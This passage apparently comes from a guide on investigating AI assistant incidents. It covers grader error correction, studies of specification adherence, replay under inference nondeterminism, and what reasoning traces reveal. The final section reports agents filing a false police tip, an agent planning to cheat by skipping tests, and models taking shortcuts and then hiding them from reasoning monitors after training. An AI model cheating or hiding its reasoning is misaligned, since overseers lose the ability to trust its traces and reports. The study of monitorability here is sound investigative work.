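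Investigators can't read 300,000 conversations themselves, so they usually use a language model to classify them. Even a fairly accurate model can badly distort the estimated rate of a rare behavior.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations contain a real violation. A grader that catches 90 per cent of violations finds 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 clean conversations, it adds 495 false alarms. The investigator then sees 585 flags, an apparent violation rate of 5.85 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent, and only about 15 per cent of the flags mark real violations.

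An investigator who knows the grader's error rates can correct the total:

true rate = (apparent rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (5.85% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 1 per cent. To estimate the error rates, people have to check a random selection of the conversations the grader passed as well as those it flagged. Checking only the flagged conversations would reveal false alarms but not missed violations. Missed violations also weaken a clean result. If the grader catches only 70 per cent of violations, a clean sample of 300 puts the rate below about 1.4 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

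The formula is less helpful when graders disagree about what a rule means. *SpecEval* tested a rule in OpenAI's Model Spec on preventing imminent harm, under which the model should give generic advice with a disclaimer that it lacks expertise. Graders marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR would prevent the harm. They applied the rule's narrow wording and missed its purpose. Running the same graders on more conversations would have repeated the mistake. The remedy is to rewrite the testable sentence and grade everything again.

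### How closely models follow published specifications

Before concluding that a reply departed from the model's intended behaviour, an investigator may want to know how common such departures are. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes behavioural evidence, which comes from observing models, from process evidence, which comes from learning what their developers do, and finds significant gaps in both. Since 2025, several studies have tried to fill the gaps in behavioural evidence.

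*SpecEval* tested 16 models from six developers. It took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used GPT-4.1 to write test prompts, keeping 20 for each statement, or 2,360 in all. In the main test, a developer's model answered the prompts and then judged whether its answers followed that developer's document, because a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules by its own judgement. Anthropic's models judged that their answers complied 81.6 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 75.9 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. Averaging the judgements of three graders from different companies changed the scores little, so models' leniency towards their own answers does not seem to explain the scores.

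The ranking is weaker evidence than the overall level. Google's document was a 2022 set of rules for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot, so Google's score may mostly reflect that newer models had different instructions. Some failures were also trivial. Many models broke OpenAI's rule that a refusal should usually be one sentence long, and Anthropic's models did badly on it because their refusals were wordy.

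*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) linked strong disagreement between models to flaws in the specification. Twelve models answered more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other, such as following a task closely and giving sound business advice. A grader scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value, and the spread of the scores measured how much the models disagreed.

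The team then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using the majority view of three graders from different companies. An answer failed if the graders found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Requests (1,000 from each group) | At least one model failed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

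The last column can help an investigator locate a fault. If one model breaks a rule that the other four follow, the fault is likely in that model. If all five fail, the rule may contain one of the contradictions or ambiguities that Zhang and colleagues found. Running a disputed request through several models that share a specification is therefore an easy way to help determine whether a model departed from its design or the design was silent.

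The graders were also a weak point, since any two of them agreed about 70 per cent of the time. On the requests that caused the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7 per cent of the time when the majority vote decided, and 49.4 per cent of the time when one grader's objection was enough to fail an answer. By choosing different grading rules, a company and its critics could honestly report failure rates that differ fivefold.

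Guo and Wolfe introduced OpenAI's tests of compliance with the Model Spec in March 2026. An overall score can hide large differences between rules. *model spec evals*, a copy of the code page for the tests, shows a sample run in which the older GPT-4o mini complied in 62 per cent of 587 samples. Its scores ranged from 39 per cent in one section of the Model Spec to 70 per cent in another.

All these studies used prompts designed to test the rules, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary conversations. Most of the models they tested are also out of date. Still, the results show that models break their rules often enough for an investigator to take the possibility seriously, and that a company can't assume a model will follow a rule just because the rule is in its instructions.

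### Replaying the conversation

To find out whether the assistant would also have recommended a product under version 13, the investigator can rebuild the system and rerun the conversation.

The rebuilt system needs the models, prompts, settings, data and code that a legal hold should have preserved. It also needs the conversation up to the disputed reply, which was the assistant's sixth, because the model's input included the five earlier replies. Tools should return the logged results instead of running new look-ups, because a calculator updated in April could change the answer.

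Even a perfect reconstruction may produce different words. The assistant ran at a temperature of 0.3, which adds some randomness. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always choose the most likely next token, but outputs still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traced the main cause to how busy the server is.

Computers round sums, so the order of addition can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model performs vast numbers of such sums. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how many people are using the service, affects how the software groups the additions. If two possible next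 tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect a model's output. The effect was especially strong in models that reason at length, where a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

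Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's summary of work by Thinking Machines Lab, reports that 1,000 identical runs gave 80 different outputs. The lab's fix keeps the order of addition the same whatever the batch size, and it made every run match. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that one test took 42 seconds with the fix and 26 without it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source system for running models, adopted the approach.

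This fix helps only if the company was already using it when the incident happened. If the company switches it on afterwards, the reruns will match one another but may still differ from the reply of 10 March, which came from an ordinary server with an unknown load. To replay conversations exactly, a company has to use the fix from the start and log the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices.

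If exact replay isn't possible, the investigator can run the conversation many times and look at the spread of results. The figures below are invented and represent 200 runs under each prompt.

| Recommended under version 14 | Recommended under version 13 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 184 | 6 | The change of prompt made the recommendation far more likely |
| 190 | 180 | The assistant would probably have recommended a product anyway |
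| 4 | 5 | The reply was a rare event, or the rebuilt system lacks something that mattered |

If the second row applies, version 14 would still be an unapproved deployment, but it would have made little difference to the customer, and the bank would have to explain why it approved version 13. If the third row applies, the investigator should go back and check the reconstruction before concluding that the customer was unlucky.

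Reruns can also help show whether the bank's testers should have caught a fault. In the first row, version 13 produced a recommendation 3 per cent of the time. A tester who asked the question 20 times would have had a 54 per cent chance of seeing no recommendation, so missing the fault would not prove the tester was careless. After asking 200 times, the tester would almost certainly have seen one.

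Replay is harder for agents. A small difference at the third step may mean that the disputed action never comes up in the rerun. It is often better to restore everything the agent had seen up to that action and rerun that step many times. These results can't replace the log, because they show only what the system tends to do, not what it did on 10 March.

### What a reasoning trace can show

Reruns can identify what changes a model's behaviour, but an investigator may also want to know why the model acted as it did. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists incidents from 2026, including a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department. A log of actions would look the same whether an agent had mistaken a test for reality, taken a shortcut or set out to deceive. The reasoning trace is the obvious place to look for the difference.

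Traces can reveal what an agent intended. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning showed that it planned to cheat by skipping tests of its code, and METR got most of what it learned about the agents' motives in the Hugging Face break-in from traces. But a trace is also text generated by the model, and it may omit some of what influenced the answer.

Training can make the omissions worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes it, gives these results:

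- Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the 26 per cent is treated as a rise in the number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there would be 1,260 by the end. The model mentioned 888 of the original 1,000 in its reasoning and left out 112. By the end it would mention about 801 and leave out about 459. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts and reported an improvement, even though the total had risen.

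The run was small and not part of any released model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The explanation is fairly secure, though, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Ezell and colleagues also cite earlier research by Baker and colleagues, who found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. An investigator should ask whether a developer penalised its model's reasoning, because the answer affects how strongly a trace with no mention of cheating counts as evidence that the model did not cheat.

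If a model takes a shortcut in 10 per cent of its answers and never mentions one it hasn't taken, a trace that mentions no shortcut lowers the probability that the model took one from 10 per cent to 1.2 per cent at the start of Google's run, but only to 3.9 per cent at the end. Such a trace is still evidence that the model took no shortcut, but about three times as many shortcuts go unmentioned at the end of the run as at the start.

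Models can also do more reasoning without writing it down than they used to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on their work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Choosing a mortgage from a catalogue is probably easier than that, so a current model could make the whole choice without leaving any of its reasoning in the trace.

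Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at this, but nobody knew when the model was released because the benchmark that measures the ability did not yet exist. This ability is a reason not to treat a trace as proof that a model did or didn't do something wrong, although it doesn't show that models leave things out in ordinary use.

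Researchers often test traces by planting a hint in a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the trace never mentions it, the trace has left out a cause. An investigator can run a similar test with a replay. Suppose the trace for 10 March gives the tracker's low initial rate as the reason for suggesting it. The investigator raises that rate in a copy of the catalogue and runs the conversation another 200 times. If the assistant usually switches to a different product, the stated reason probably mattered. If it still suggests the tracker, something else led to the suggestion, and the investigator can try changing the order of the products or the wording of version 14.
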